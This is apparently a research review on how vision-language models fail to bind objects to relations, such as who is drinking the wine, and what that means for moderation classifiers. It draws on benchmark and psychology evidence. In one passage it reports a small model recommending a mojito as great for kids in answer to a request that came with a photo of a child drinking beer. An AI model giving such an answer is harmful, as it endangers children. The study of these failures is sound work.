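# Relational binding failures in vision-language models and their consequences for content moderation

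## Binding, relations and what a moderation classifier has to decide

Content moderation is deciding which posts, pictures and videos an online service will carry, restrict or remove. Services leave much of the first sorting to classifiers, programs that label or score each item under a set of rules. Developers increasingly build classifiers for pictures on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together and return text or a score. Much of what a classifier must catch is visible in a single thing, such as a naked body or an open wound. Pictures that break a rule only because of how the things in them relate to one another are harder to classify.

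Two photographs could show the same adult and child at the same table. In image A, the adult is drinking wine and the child is drinking milk. In image B, the drinks are swapped. A list of what each image contains would be the same (an adult, a child, wine, milk and drinking), but only image B breaks a child-safety rule such as the one in YouTube's *Child safety policy*, which bars content that shows minors drinking alcohol.

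Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, use a similar case. They write the harm as a triple, child–drinking–wine, and compare it with two harmless cases: an adult drinking wine, and a child next to a wine bottle but not drinking from it. They aim to make a model forget the triple without forgetting children, wine or drinking. A moderation classifier similarly has to flag the triple and allow the harmless cases.

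### Binding, roles and object lists

Binding is the assignment of each feature, action or role to the right object when several objects are present. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to how the brain joins colour, shape and texture into one perceived thing. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) describe the same problem in software in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. If a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear, a red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The result is what they call an "indiscriminate bag of features", from which later layers cannot recover which colour went with which fruit. If the four units instead represent adult, child, wine and milk, those layers receive the same input for images A and B.

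A relation is how two or more things stand to each other, such as holding, drinking, aiming at or standing beside. Many relations have a direction, from an agent that performs the action to a patient that the action is done to. In image B, the child is the agent of the drinking and the wine is the patient. An image's object list contains its objects, features and actions, but not which belongs to which. Two images with the same object list but different relations form a relation-swapped pair. The swap can change which things are paired, as with the wine and the milk, or reverse the roles, as when a police officer aims a gun at a man in one image and the man aims it at the officer in the other.

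Relational harm is harm that depends on a relation between objects in one image and is absent when that relation changes. Combination harm arises only when someone reads an image together with text or other images, and each item is harmless alone. Platform rules already cover both. YouTube prohibits showing minors using firearms unsupervised, a rule that depends on who holds the gun and whether a supervising adult is present. The same policy prohibits "aggregating innocent content of minors" for sexual gratification, even if no single clip breaks the rules.

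### Three levels of relation

At the lowest level, a feature belongs to an object, as when the car is red and the dog is blue. At the next level, an object relates to another object in the same image, as the child does to the wine. At the third level, an image relates to a text or other images outside its frame.

Examples of the top level are quite different from the wine and milk examples. *Unveiling Covert Toxicity in Multimodal Data via Toxicity Association Graphs* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges image-text pairs. Under these instructions, a picture of a bottle of bleach with the words "drink it" counts as a risk, but a picture of a knife with a remark about nice weather does not. For sets of pictures, the instructions for writing topics in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) specify themes whose unsafe meaning emerges only from the relation among harmless-looking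 elements, and exclude any theme that a single gun, knife or corpse would dominate.

A model's performance on one level doesn't establish how well it performs on another. A patch of a photograph that covers a red car is both red and car-shaped, so a detector that works patch by patch can register "red car" without comparing regions. Drinking involves two regions, and the model has to distinguish the drinker from the drink. A model could therefore bind colours well and roles badly. The reverse is also possible, because a network might learn a child with a wine glass at its lips as a single visual pattern. The bleach example requires no binding inside the picture. The model has to recognise one object, read two words and use knowledge of what bleach does to people, so a failure there would be evidence about knowledge or inference.

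Much of the most exact research on binding concerns colours. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, measured how well models separate captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" from versions with the colours swapped, and states that the measurement does not cover relations or counting.

### The limit on a classifier that depends only on the object list

Suppose a classifier's output depends only on an image's object list, L. Images A and B have the same L, so they get the same score, and any threshold puts both on the same side. This holds whether the classifier is a weighted sum, a decision tree or a very large neural network. More training data can improve the estimate of how often images with that list are harmful, but it cannot help the classifier distinguish A from B.

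Call that frequency q: of all images with list L, a share q is harmful. The classifier has one decision to make for the whole group. If it passes them all, it is wrong on the harmful ones and its error is q. If it flags them all, its error is 1 − q. It might also flag at random, with probability p, and then its expected error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point lies at one of the two ends, and the error on these images is at least min(q, 1 − q). This is a special case of a textbook result, which Davenport and Romberg (2017) derive in their lecture notes on statistical learning for the best possible classifier given any fixed set of features. Across all of a platform's images, the unavoidable error is the average of min(q, 1 − q) over the object lists, weighted by how often each occurs.

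When harm is rare, the bound still allows high accuracy. If two in a hundred pictures with a given object list are harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 98% accurate on them but catches none of the harmful ones. Recall (the share of harmful items flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) reveal the problem. Within one object list both equal p, whatever the value of q, so raising recall by one point also raises the false-positive rate by one point, as it would if the classifier flagged pictures at random. On a test split evenly between image A and image B, accuracy is 50%.

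The argument concerns the information in an object list, so it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system reduces an image to such a list. Photographs of teenagers drinking at a party differ from photographs of a family dinner in many ways besides who holds the glass. A classifier can do well on ordinary traffic by detecting paper cups and the absence of adults, both of which the object list shows. To find out whether a classifier uses the relation, a tester has to keep the objects the same and change only the relation between them.

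Some harms consist only of certain things appearing together, and a list of what is present is enough to detect them. If "child" and "wine" each have a weight of 1 and the classifier flags any total above 1.5, it flags the two together but neither alone. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) define harmful combinations this way, as conjunctions of concepts, in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. Their example is kids, drink and wine, which together give the theme "underage drinking".

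Image B satisfies that conjunction, but so do image A and a christening lunch where the children drink juice. A rule of this form reaches full recall, but it also flags every harmless image with the same contents. If two in every hundred such images are harmful, it wrongly flags 98 to catch 2. A more elaborate function of the list can express finer conditions, such as "child and wine, unless there is also an altar", but it still cannot separate A from B.

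Some systems openly accept that tradeoff. *HOD* (2023), a dataset for training detectors of harmful objects, includes alcohol, guns and cigarettes on the ground that exposure to such objects can itself harm young viewers. Under that policy image A is also a violation, and binding doesn't matter until a platform wants to allow some images of these objects, such as wine at dinner.

### Kinds of image classifier

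*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five conventional image classifiers with three built on VLMs. These eight cover the main designs, so they help show how close real classifiers come to the object-list case.

NudeNet, a detector of sexual imagery, is a fixed-category network. Its developers trained it from scratch on labelled photographs, and it can return only the categories in its training data. The network receives every pixel, so with enough labelled examples it could learn what children drinking alcohol looks like. The labels, rather than the design, restrict such a network to a list of objects. If annotators mark pictures for "alcohol", training rewards the network for finding alcohol, regardless of who is drinking it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that a new rule then requires new labels and a retrained network.

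Four of the five conventional classifiers rest on CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder turns an image into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector, and the inner product of the two measures how well they match. The four classifiers use these vectors in different ways. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion checks pictures against 20 sensitive concepts such as "nude". Q16 compares the image vector with two text vectors that its developers optimised to represent morally positive and morally negative pictures. MultiHeaded and NSFW_Detector use only the image vector, on which they train a small linear classifier, or head.

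Researchers disagree about whether a CLIP vector can represent binding. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a proof that no space of this kind can represent basic image content together with attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. Lo restates the conditions for content and binding and shows that vectors meeting them exist. The disagreement appears to come from one step in the proof. Kang and colleagues require an image of two objects to score higher for each of them than for any absent object. They then take the vector that best meets this requirement, which is the sum of the two objects' vectors, and derive the contradiction from that sum. Lo requires only that the ranking be correct, which leaves room for the vector to store the pairing as well. On this reading, the geometry permits binding, and CLIP lacks it for some other reason.

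Lo's explanation is that training barely rewards binding. CLIP learns by scoring the right caption above wrong ones, and wrong captions from the web rarely contain the same words paired differently. Let π be the share of such cases. A model that ignores pairings has a training loss at most about π log 2 higher than one that binds, plus a remainder that is tiny when unrelated captions are easy to tell apart. If π is one in a thousand, that is 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for pure guessing. Lo also proves a counterpart to the object-list limit. If the text encoder's output depends only on which words occur, a caption and its swapped version get the same vector, so no image encoder can do better than chance at choosing between them.

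For moderation, it matters where CLIP loses the pairing between objects and their attributes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested this on synthetic scenes with two objects. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped 50 to 56% of the time. The researchers then trained linear classifiers to identify a given object's attribute from CLIP's image vectors alone. The classifiers were 95 to 99% accurate on combinations absent from their training data, where guessing would give 12 to 25%.

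The second result should be discounted somewhat, because Koishigarina and colleagues also trained an image encoder to register attributes without tying them to objects, and the same kind of linear classifier still reached 66% on its vectors, against 96% on CLIP's. The evidence for binding is the 30-point gap, which is still wide. It suggests that a head trained on image vectors, such as MultiHeaded's, has access to information that a filter comparing images with phrases does not. The experiments covered only attributes, so they do not show whether the vectors also record who is drinking.

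The remaining kind is a VLM prompted with a policy. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP an image and a written definition of an unsafe category, asked for a classification, and used a small language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain. Such a prompt can express a relation in ordinary words, such as "a child drinking alcohol", which a list of object categories cannot do. Developers have also trained VLMs specifically for moderation. These are guard models, a term that covers any classifier or prompted VLM that labels content safe or unsafe under a written policy. Many guard models have a fixed taxonomy. Piao and colleagues count nine categories for LlavaGuard and fourteen for Llama Guard, and note that adding a category to either requires retraining.

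Their own test shows how much a verdict depends on the policy. They labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive to 59% under the strictest. A VLM therefore has to both identify the child as the one drinking and match that fact to the clause that forbids it. It can represent both in principle, but it may still inherit weaknesses from CLIP-like models, since Kang and colleagues observe that most VLMs contain one as a core component.

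### Three places where a relational harm can get lost

Suppose a VLM labels image B safe. The mistake can have arisen at any of three places.

A model may fail to flag an image of a child drinking wine at a family table for one of three reasons. It may misidentify the objects or people, labelling the wine as grape juice or the child as a short adult. It may identify them correctly but bind them wrongly, placing the wine in the adult's hand, an error that resembles what psychologists studying human vision call an illusory conjunction. Or it may detect that the child is drinking wine but not connect the scene with the rule, or give more weight to the cheerful family setting. Asking the model three questions can help to tell these errors apart.

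| Place of loss | What is in the picture? | Who is drinking the wine? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Child or wine missing | No reliable answer | Safe |
| Binding | Complete list | The adult | Safe |
| On the way to the verdict | Complete list | The child | Safe |

The last column is the same in every row, so a benchmark that records only verdicts cannot show where the fault lies. Different faults also need different remedies. Sharper images may fix a failure of perception but do nothing for a model that already describes the scene correctly.

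There are well-documented cases of models describing an image correctly but failing to use that information in their verdict. In an example from *MultiTrust* (2024), a benchmark for an earlier generation of models, InternLM-XC2 correctly described a hand holding a glass of beer. When asked whether anything in the picture was unsuitable for people taking cephalosporins, a class of antibiotics, it did not identify the risk, while GPT-4-Vision advised avoiding alcohol.

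A newer example is closer to the wine and the milk. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes a test in which the small model Qwen3.5-2B received a request for party cocktails with a photograph of a child drinking beer. When asked to score safety, the model rated this photograph as less safe than one of a bar counter. Yet its answer to the request contained no warning and recommended a mojito as great for kids. Information that was available for the score did not shape the answer. However, the comparison does not show that the model had bound the beer to the child, because the two photographs contain different objects and the child's presence alone could account for the score.

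Questions in the table such as "Who is drinking the wine?" direct the model to the relation at issue. A correct answer shows that the relation could be obtained from the image, but not that the model had worked it out and disregarded it when prompted only for a verdict. Correct verdicts also need cautious interpretation, because a classifier that flags image B may have reacted only to a child and wine appearing in the same picture, and only its verdict on image A can settle whether it did.

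## How human vision and vision-language models mix up features

A model that wrongly places the wine in the adult's hand makes a kind of mistake that psychologists documented in people decades before VLMs existed. Some researchers now argue that people and models make it for the same reason. If so, looking at one thing at a time, which works for people, might also work for models. Nearly all the evidence concerns colours and shapes, so it is only indirect evidence about how models match people to drinks.

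### Searching for a feature and for a combination

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that human vision works in two stages. The visual system first registers colours, orientations and other simple features automatically, across the whole scene at once. Attention then moves from place to place and joins the features at each location into an object. The visual system can wrongly combine features that attention has not reached.

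Their first experiment used visual search. Six people looked at cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters and pressed one of two keys to report whether a target was present. The other letters were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was a green T, which shares its colour with half the other letters and its shape with the rest, so people could identify it only by combining colour and shape. In the other condition the target was a blue letter or an S, so one feature was enough to identify it, although people still had to watch for both colour and shape.

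When a single-feature target was present, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds to the search. In the regressions in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, each extra letter added 29 milliseconds to the search for the green T when it was present and 67 when it was absent. If people check letters one at a time, the first figure should be half the second, which is roughly what the paper found. Suppose each letter takes t milliseconds to check. Someone who finds no target among n letters has checked them all, taking tn milliseconds. Someone who finds the target has checked (n + 1)/2 letters on average, so the search time rises half as steeply as n grows.

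Treisman and Gelade also considered whether practice could create a dedicated detector for green Ts, which would make the checking unnecessary. Two people continued for 1,664 trials and showed no sign of switching to a parallel search.

A later experiment in the same paper tested the role of location. People saw a brief display and reported which of two targets it contained and where. When they placed a combination target far from its true location, they named it correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. For single-feature targets placed equally wrongly, they were correct 68% of the time. People can apparently notice that something red is present without knowing where it is, but they have to locate a red T to know that the color and shape belong together.

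### Illusory conjunctions

If attention joins features, people whose attention is diverted should report objects that were never there. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Schmidt, 1982) reports such errors in several tasks. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes one of these tasks in detail. People briefly saw a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a target, such as a red N, had appeared.

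Two of the displays did not contain the target, a red N. One had a green N, a red X and a blue S, so red and the N were both present but in different letters. In the other, the X was brown, so nothing was red. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of trials with the first display and 22% with the second. When the target was present, they reported it on 68% of trials. Mistaking green for red could cause a false alarm with either display, so the evidence that people wrongly combined the X's color with the N's shape is the 13-point difference.

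Prinzmetal found the same effect with lines. Twelve people looked for a plus sign in displays that lasted 80 milliseconds on average. They reported a plus that wasn't there on 18.5% of trials when the display held one vertical and one horizontal line, but on 6% when both lines had the same orientation. They also made the error more often when the two lines lay in the same row of circles (22%) than when the lines were equally far apart but in different rows (15%). People therefore mix up features more readily within what they see as one group.

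Psychologists still disagree about whether inattention is the cause. Henderson and McClelland (2020) review the dispute in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. In another of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments, the errors disappeared when people no longer had to report the digits. But that version also gave people less to remember and used a cue to show them in advance where to look. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) suggested in *Illusory Conjunctions* that the mix-up might happen in memory while people report the digits. Henderson and McClelland tested this by telling people only after the display which report to give first. Reporting the letter first weakened the effect but did not remove it.

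*Demystifying visual awareness* offers a different objection. Experimenters adjusted the display time until the task was neither trivial nor hopeless, and people make the most obvious errors at that level of difficulty, including conjunction errors. On that view, the task was too complex to do all at once, and there is no need for a special mechanism that binds features together. *The eye that binds*, a later preregistered study, supports real misperception over guessing. It found conjunction errors in most participants, with large individual differences, and more of them for the left-hand letter, which people tended to report first and with more confidence.

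Henderson and McClelland also argue that researchers have treated two different errors as one. Most published cases involve letters close to one another, where crowding, a limit on how well people can see an item with others close by, could explain the result. Those errors occur even when the display stays up for 15 seconds and there is no competing task. Only errors between widely separated letters are good evidence about attention, and these are rarer and usually require a brief display, a competing task and a pattern that masks the letters afterwards.

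### Recognising roles at a glance

In *Getting the Gist of Events*, Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell (2013) showed people photographs of two-person events, such as kicking and pushing, for 37 or 73 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Even then, people could recognise the action and tell the agent from the patient.

Posture seems to be part of the explanation, since agents tend to have an arm or leg stretched out. In a further experiment with identical twins as actors, the researchers varied whether the patient also had agent-like features of this kind. When the patient did, people identified the roles less accurately in brief displays, but not when they had two seconds to look. An outstretched arm is a feature of one body, so a viewer can use it to guess the agent without working out the relation between two people. That guess would be wrong for a photograph of someone raising their arms to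 block a blow.

Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland (2018) found that people register roles even when the task doesn't require it. Participants viewed a series of pictures and only had to locate the person of a given gender or shirt colour in each one. They were slower when that person's role had switched between agent and patient since the previous picture.

People can also fill in a relation they haven't checked with the one they expect. Treisman and Gelade thought that experience guides how unattended features combine, so that people rarely see a blue sun in a yellow sky. A viewer who had registered an adult, a child, wine and milk, but not who was drinking what, would presumably assume that the adult was drinking the wine and the child the milk, which is harmless. If models do the same, binding errors will cause more missed violations than false alarms, but none of these experiments tested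 that conjecture.

### Why reused features interfere

*No Coincidence, George* (Frankland et al., 2021) proposes a reason why a visual system would have a binding problem. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane et al., 2024) explains that reason by contrasting two ways to represent a scene.

A conjunctive code has a separate unit for each combination of features, such as red squares, blue squares or red circles. Two objects in a scene activate two different units, so their features don't get mixed up. But ten colours and ten shapes need 100 units, and what the system learns about red squares doesn't carry over to red circles.

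A compositional code reuses one unit for red and one for square wherever they occur. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 units, and anything learned about red carries over to every red object. The cost comes when several objects appear together, because

(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle).

The two scenes produce the same total, which is the problem Greff and colleagues described with the red apple and green pear. A system with a compositional code can avoid this problem by processing one object at a time, so that no other object's features are active. On this account, people can recognise combinations they have never met because they use a compositional code, but that code also forces them to search for a green T slowly, one object at a time.

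Conjunctive coding needs even more detectors when it has to cover relations. With 1,000 kinds of thing and 100 actions, there are 1,000 × 100 × 1,000, or 100 million, possible triples of agent, action and patient. A moderation service doesn't need them all, and it could train a dedicated detector for "child drinking wine". But that detector would be a conjunctive code for one rule, and it wouldn't help detect a child smoking or a child holding a gun.

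### The same tests on vision-language models

Campbell and colleagues were the first to state this account for VLMs. They tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, all since superseded, on tasks from vision psychology. In the search task, each image had between 4 and 50 distractors. All four models were perfect at detecting a green circle among red circles, however many there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were about 90% accurate with five objects and got substantially worse as the number grew.

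This comparison is less controlled than Treisman and Gelade's. A model needs only colour to find a green circle among red ones, but to find a green L it must also tell small letters apart, so some of the decline could come from illegible letters. Treisman and Gelade avoided this problem by using the same distractors in both conditions and including a shape among the single-feature targets. Campbell and colleagues got the same pattern with 3D spheres and cubes, but their easy condition also required only colour.

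Their scene-description task is better evidence. The models had to list every object in scenes of 8 to 15 coloured shapes, and the researchers counted each scene's "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that loses track of the pairings could report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. Legibility is a less likely explanation for these errors, because the scenes differed in how colours and shapes were shared as well as in how many objects they held. However, the researchers measured error as the distance between the true and reported descriptions, which counts every kind of mistake, so the results do not show how many of the extra errors were illusory conjunctions.

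The models also counted accurately up to about five objects, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond that. People have a similar limit of four to six objects when they cannot count them one by one. The models counted best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

Campbell and colleagues infer from the errors that VLMs use compositional codes, since conjunctive codes would not interfere. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues looked for compositional codes directly in the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026). They gave the model images of single letters in every combination of four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of combinations. With a compositional code, the vector for a red L should be fairly similar to those for a red T and a green L but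 unlike the one for a green T, whereas with a conjunctive code it should be equally unlike all three. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

The 0.63 is not evidence of a partly conjunctive code, because a purely compositional model would score about the same as Qwen2.5-VL. The two ideal patterns correlate with each other because both give each combination a perfect match with itself. If pairs that share one feature count as half similar, the correlation between the patterns across the full 16-by-16 grid is also 0.63. Haputhanthri and colleagues found the same ordering, with lower correlations, in LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 and 0.56) and Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46).

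Each of these images contained only one object, so the results show that the models reuse features but not that reuse causes errors. To investigate that link, Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL's attention in search displays of 50 objects. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. Distractors that shared a colour or shape with the target received more attention than distractors that shared neither, as the interference account predicts.

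### How much binding information survives

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, developed a way to measure how much a model's representation of an image records about which features go together. Let O record which colour-shape combinations are in a scene, F record which colours and shapes are in it, and Z be the model's representation of the image. Binding information is

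I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about O before seeing Z, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. F is the equivalent of an object list. To find out what Z adds to such a list, Huang and colleagues subtract I(F; Z), the information that Z carries about F.

Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly for a large network, so the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict O from Z. A probe's average loss is at least H(O | Z), so the method gives a lower bound on the binding information, and a better probe may find more.

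DINOv2, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. The test scenes contained 18 coloured shapes, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which combinations were present. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits from the summary vector and 36.8 from the patch vectors.

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) found a larger difference with SigLIP, a contrastive model. They trained two kinds of classifier to identify the colour and shape of a small target among 10 to 50 other objects. One kind received a single vector for the whole image, while the other learned to weight the image patches so that it could focus on the target. They then tested the classifiers on relation-swapped pairs, in which the target exchanged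 its colour, shape or both with another object, while the positions and the overall counts of colours and shapes stayed the same. A classifier scored only if it got both images right, which guessing among six answers would achieve 2.8% of the time.

| Test | One vector for the whole image | Selected patches |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: binding information recovered | 48.5% | 92.2% |
| Michalkiewicz and colleagues: synthetic pairs both right | at most 3.5% | 93.5% |
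| Michalkiewicz and colleagues: photograph questions both right | about 4% | 17% |

Averaging the patch vectors explains much of the loss. If a change affects M of an image's N patches, the overall average moves by only M/N of the average change in those patches. A wine glass that covers 4 of 576 patches contributes 0.7% of the average, and differences elsewhere in the picture can easily outweigh it.

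Selecting the right patches is not always enough to identify colours in photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. Even a classifier that received the correct region for each question got both colours right only 33% of the time. So part of the difficulty in ordinary pictures must lie in recognising the colour, or in what the patch vectors contain, rather than in finding the right place.

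Classifiers that use a linear head on CLIP's image vector, like those Qu and colleagues tested, may have particular trouble with binding. On DINOv2's summary vector, a linear probe recovered only 0.8% of the binding information beyond what the features explained, while a deeper network recovered 42.4%. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear classifiers did far better on CLIP's vectors, but their scenes had two objects each, compared with 18 in the DINOv2 test. A linear head might therefore work on a close-up of one person with one drink but fail on a photo of a crowded party.

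Most VLMs pass the patch vectors on to their language model, which therefore receives more binding information than a filter that uses only the summary. Huang and colleagues point out that the language model does not necessarily use this information.

### Binding by position

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how one VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, uses the image patches. They gave the model an image of several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one of them. In the middle layers, one group of components computed the position of the remaining object. In later layers, another group used that position to retrieve the colour and shape from the patches there. Assouel and colleagues call the model's internal code for a position a position ID. It works as an index because it stays the same whatever object is there.

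To test this explanation, the researchers asked the model for the colour of one shape in a grid of four and swapped two objects' position IDs inside the network. When they did this in the layers that fetch features, the model's answer switched to the other object's colour with 93 to 99% effectiveness, which amounts to inducing an illusory conjunction.

They also traced the model's ordinary errors to these position IDs. When nine objects shared three colours and three shapes, the model completed the caption correctly 89% of the time, compared with 99% when every object had its own colour and shape. With 16 objects, accuracy was 59% when features were shared and 79% when they were more varied. The position IDs were weaker in scenes where objects shared more features. When the researchers replaced them with average IDs from the more varied scenes, accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70%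 with 16, closing about half of each gap. They don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs, or how many other models work this way.

### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for a common cause is that people and models both do worse when objects share features, beyond any effect of the number of objects. Both also seem to rely on location in similar ways to match features to objects. Treisman and Gelade's participants could not identify a combination of features when they badly misjudged its location, and Qwen2-VL reported the wrong colour when its position codes were swapped.

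The conditions that produce the errors are less alike. People make attention-related errors when a display disappears within a fraction of a second and another task competes for their attention. A model has access to the picture throughout, but the computation available for each word of its answer is limited because a fixed number of layers has to process all the objects together. Campbell and colleagues compare this to a person forced to respond quickly. However, they measured accuracy because they could not measure search times in the models, so they did not reproduce the pattern of 29 and 67 milliseconds that is the main evidence for serial checking in people.

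Some of the models' errors may also be closer to crowding. When Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in synthetic 3D scenes so that objects hid more of one another, the share of binding information that a probe could recover, beyond the features, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. This matters for moderation because a hand usually covers part of the glass or weapon it holds. Sharper images might help with that, since a higher-resolution version of CLIP retained more binding information in one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons. They probably would not prevent interference between shared features.

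A practical test of the analogy is whether inspecting objects one by one removes the errors. Asking for a list is not enough. Campbell and colleagues' search prompts told the models to describe each shape before answering, and accuracy still fell as the number of objects grew.

Physically separating the objects worked better. In a task that required comparing pairs of shapes, Campbell and colleagues showed the pairs either in one image or in separate images. With separate images, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at reporting every feature, and from 80% to 91% at stating how the two shapes in a pair were related. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60% on the full analogy problem, but it reported every feature correctly in both versions, so its difficulty there was mostly not with binding. A moderator could not use this method as freely, because cutting the picture of the family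 dinner into one image per object would remove the evidence of who is drinking the wine.

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL to point, which means writing out each object's coordinates, then its shape and colour, before answering. They trained another version to answer directly. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the test images contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing version still performed well. In the counting task, the training images had up to ten objects and the test images had 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% at the larger counts, while the pointing version generalised well. The direct version had evidently learned regularities of the training images, much as a classifier might learn to associate paper cups with underage drinking.

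The model did best when it wrote each location immediately before the description, and less well when it described first or replaced the coordinates with dots. The untrained model counted very badly with the same pointing instructions, so the benefit came from the training, not the prompt. With real photographs, pointing again helped the model count beyond the range it had trained on, but the versions with and without pointing both struggled even within that range.

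Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, which is fair for their synthetic search task but too strong for photographs. They also trained on generated examples with every coordinate supplied, a method they consider impractical for a broad range of tasks. None of their tasks involved an agent and a patient. A model that pointed correctly to the adult, the child, the wine and the milk would still have to work out who was drinking what.

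## Benchmarks where only the relation between the objects changes

To test whether a model can work out how objects are related, researchers usually give it a photograph with a correct caption and a wrong one that reuses the same words or changes very few of them. A wrong caption or image this close to the right one is called a hard negative. Early models did so badly that they seemed hardly able to use relations at all. Newer models do much better, and part of the early failure came from how the tests are scored.

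### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items that four experts assembled by hand. Each item has two photographs and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each fits one photograph better than the other. One item contrasts "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

The model gives a match score to each of the four combinations. Suppose it produced these invented scores for the lightbulb item:

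| Caption | Photo of plants around a bulb | Photo of plants inside a bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Some plants surrounding a lightbulb | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| A lightbulb surrounding some plants | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The text score requires each photograph to score higher with its own caption than with the other caption. This item succeeds, because 0.31 is higher than 0.29 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. The image score requires each caption to score higher with its own photograph than with the other photograph. The item fails here, because the first caption scores 0.31 with its own photograph and 0.33 with the other. The group score requires success on both, so the item fails that too.

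A model that assigns scores at random passes each of the two text comparisons half the time, so chance is 25% for the text score. The same is true for the image score. To pass the group score, a model must score both correct image-caption combinations above both incorrect ones. There are six ways to choose which two of the four combinations score highest, all equally likely at random, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

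| System | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP, tested in 2022 | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VinVL, best group score in 2022 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 74.5 | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| The same model with two-turn prompting | 76.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | 69.8 |

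Every model that Thrush and colleagues tested had a group score below chance. A model whose scores don't reflect relations can easily get a group score of zero. Suppose it scores each pairing of a caption and a photograph as a(C) + b(I), where a(C) depends only on the caption and b(I) only on the photograph. The same caption will then score higher for both photographs, so the model will get one of them wrong every time. Random scores do better because they are sometimes in the right order by chance. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly in items whose two photographs came from the same shoot, with the same people and background. Most models had a group score of 0% on these items, while people reached 91%. These pairs are also the closest in the set to the two pictures of the family dinner.

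In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) proposed a measure that removes these general preferences. A model succeeds if its scores for the two right combinations add up to more than its scores for the two wrong ones. In the lightbulb item, the right combinations total 0.31 + 0.34 = 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.29 + 0.33 = 0.62, so the model succeeds. Each total includes both captions and both photographs once, so a and b cancel, and only the model's sensitivity to the pairing remains. Under this measure, the score of SigLIP-B16, a contrastive model, rose from 10.25% to 67%, and that of GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%.

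The new measure also raises the chance score from 17% to 50%, so SigLIP's 67% is a modest result. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance, but the comparison is unfair to people. The human score of 85.5% is an ordinary group score from crowdworkers who saw one photograph and one caption at a time, while the new measure uses the fact that the two photographs and two captions form two pairs. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do much better too if they saw all four together.

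GPT-4.1 has the highest ordinary group score in the table, at 69.75%. The model dates from April 2025. Zhu and colleagues used it because GPT-5 did not then provide the log-probabilities they needed to compute match scores. Closed models have improved a great deal since, so this figure probably understates what the best ones can now do.

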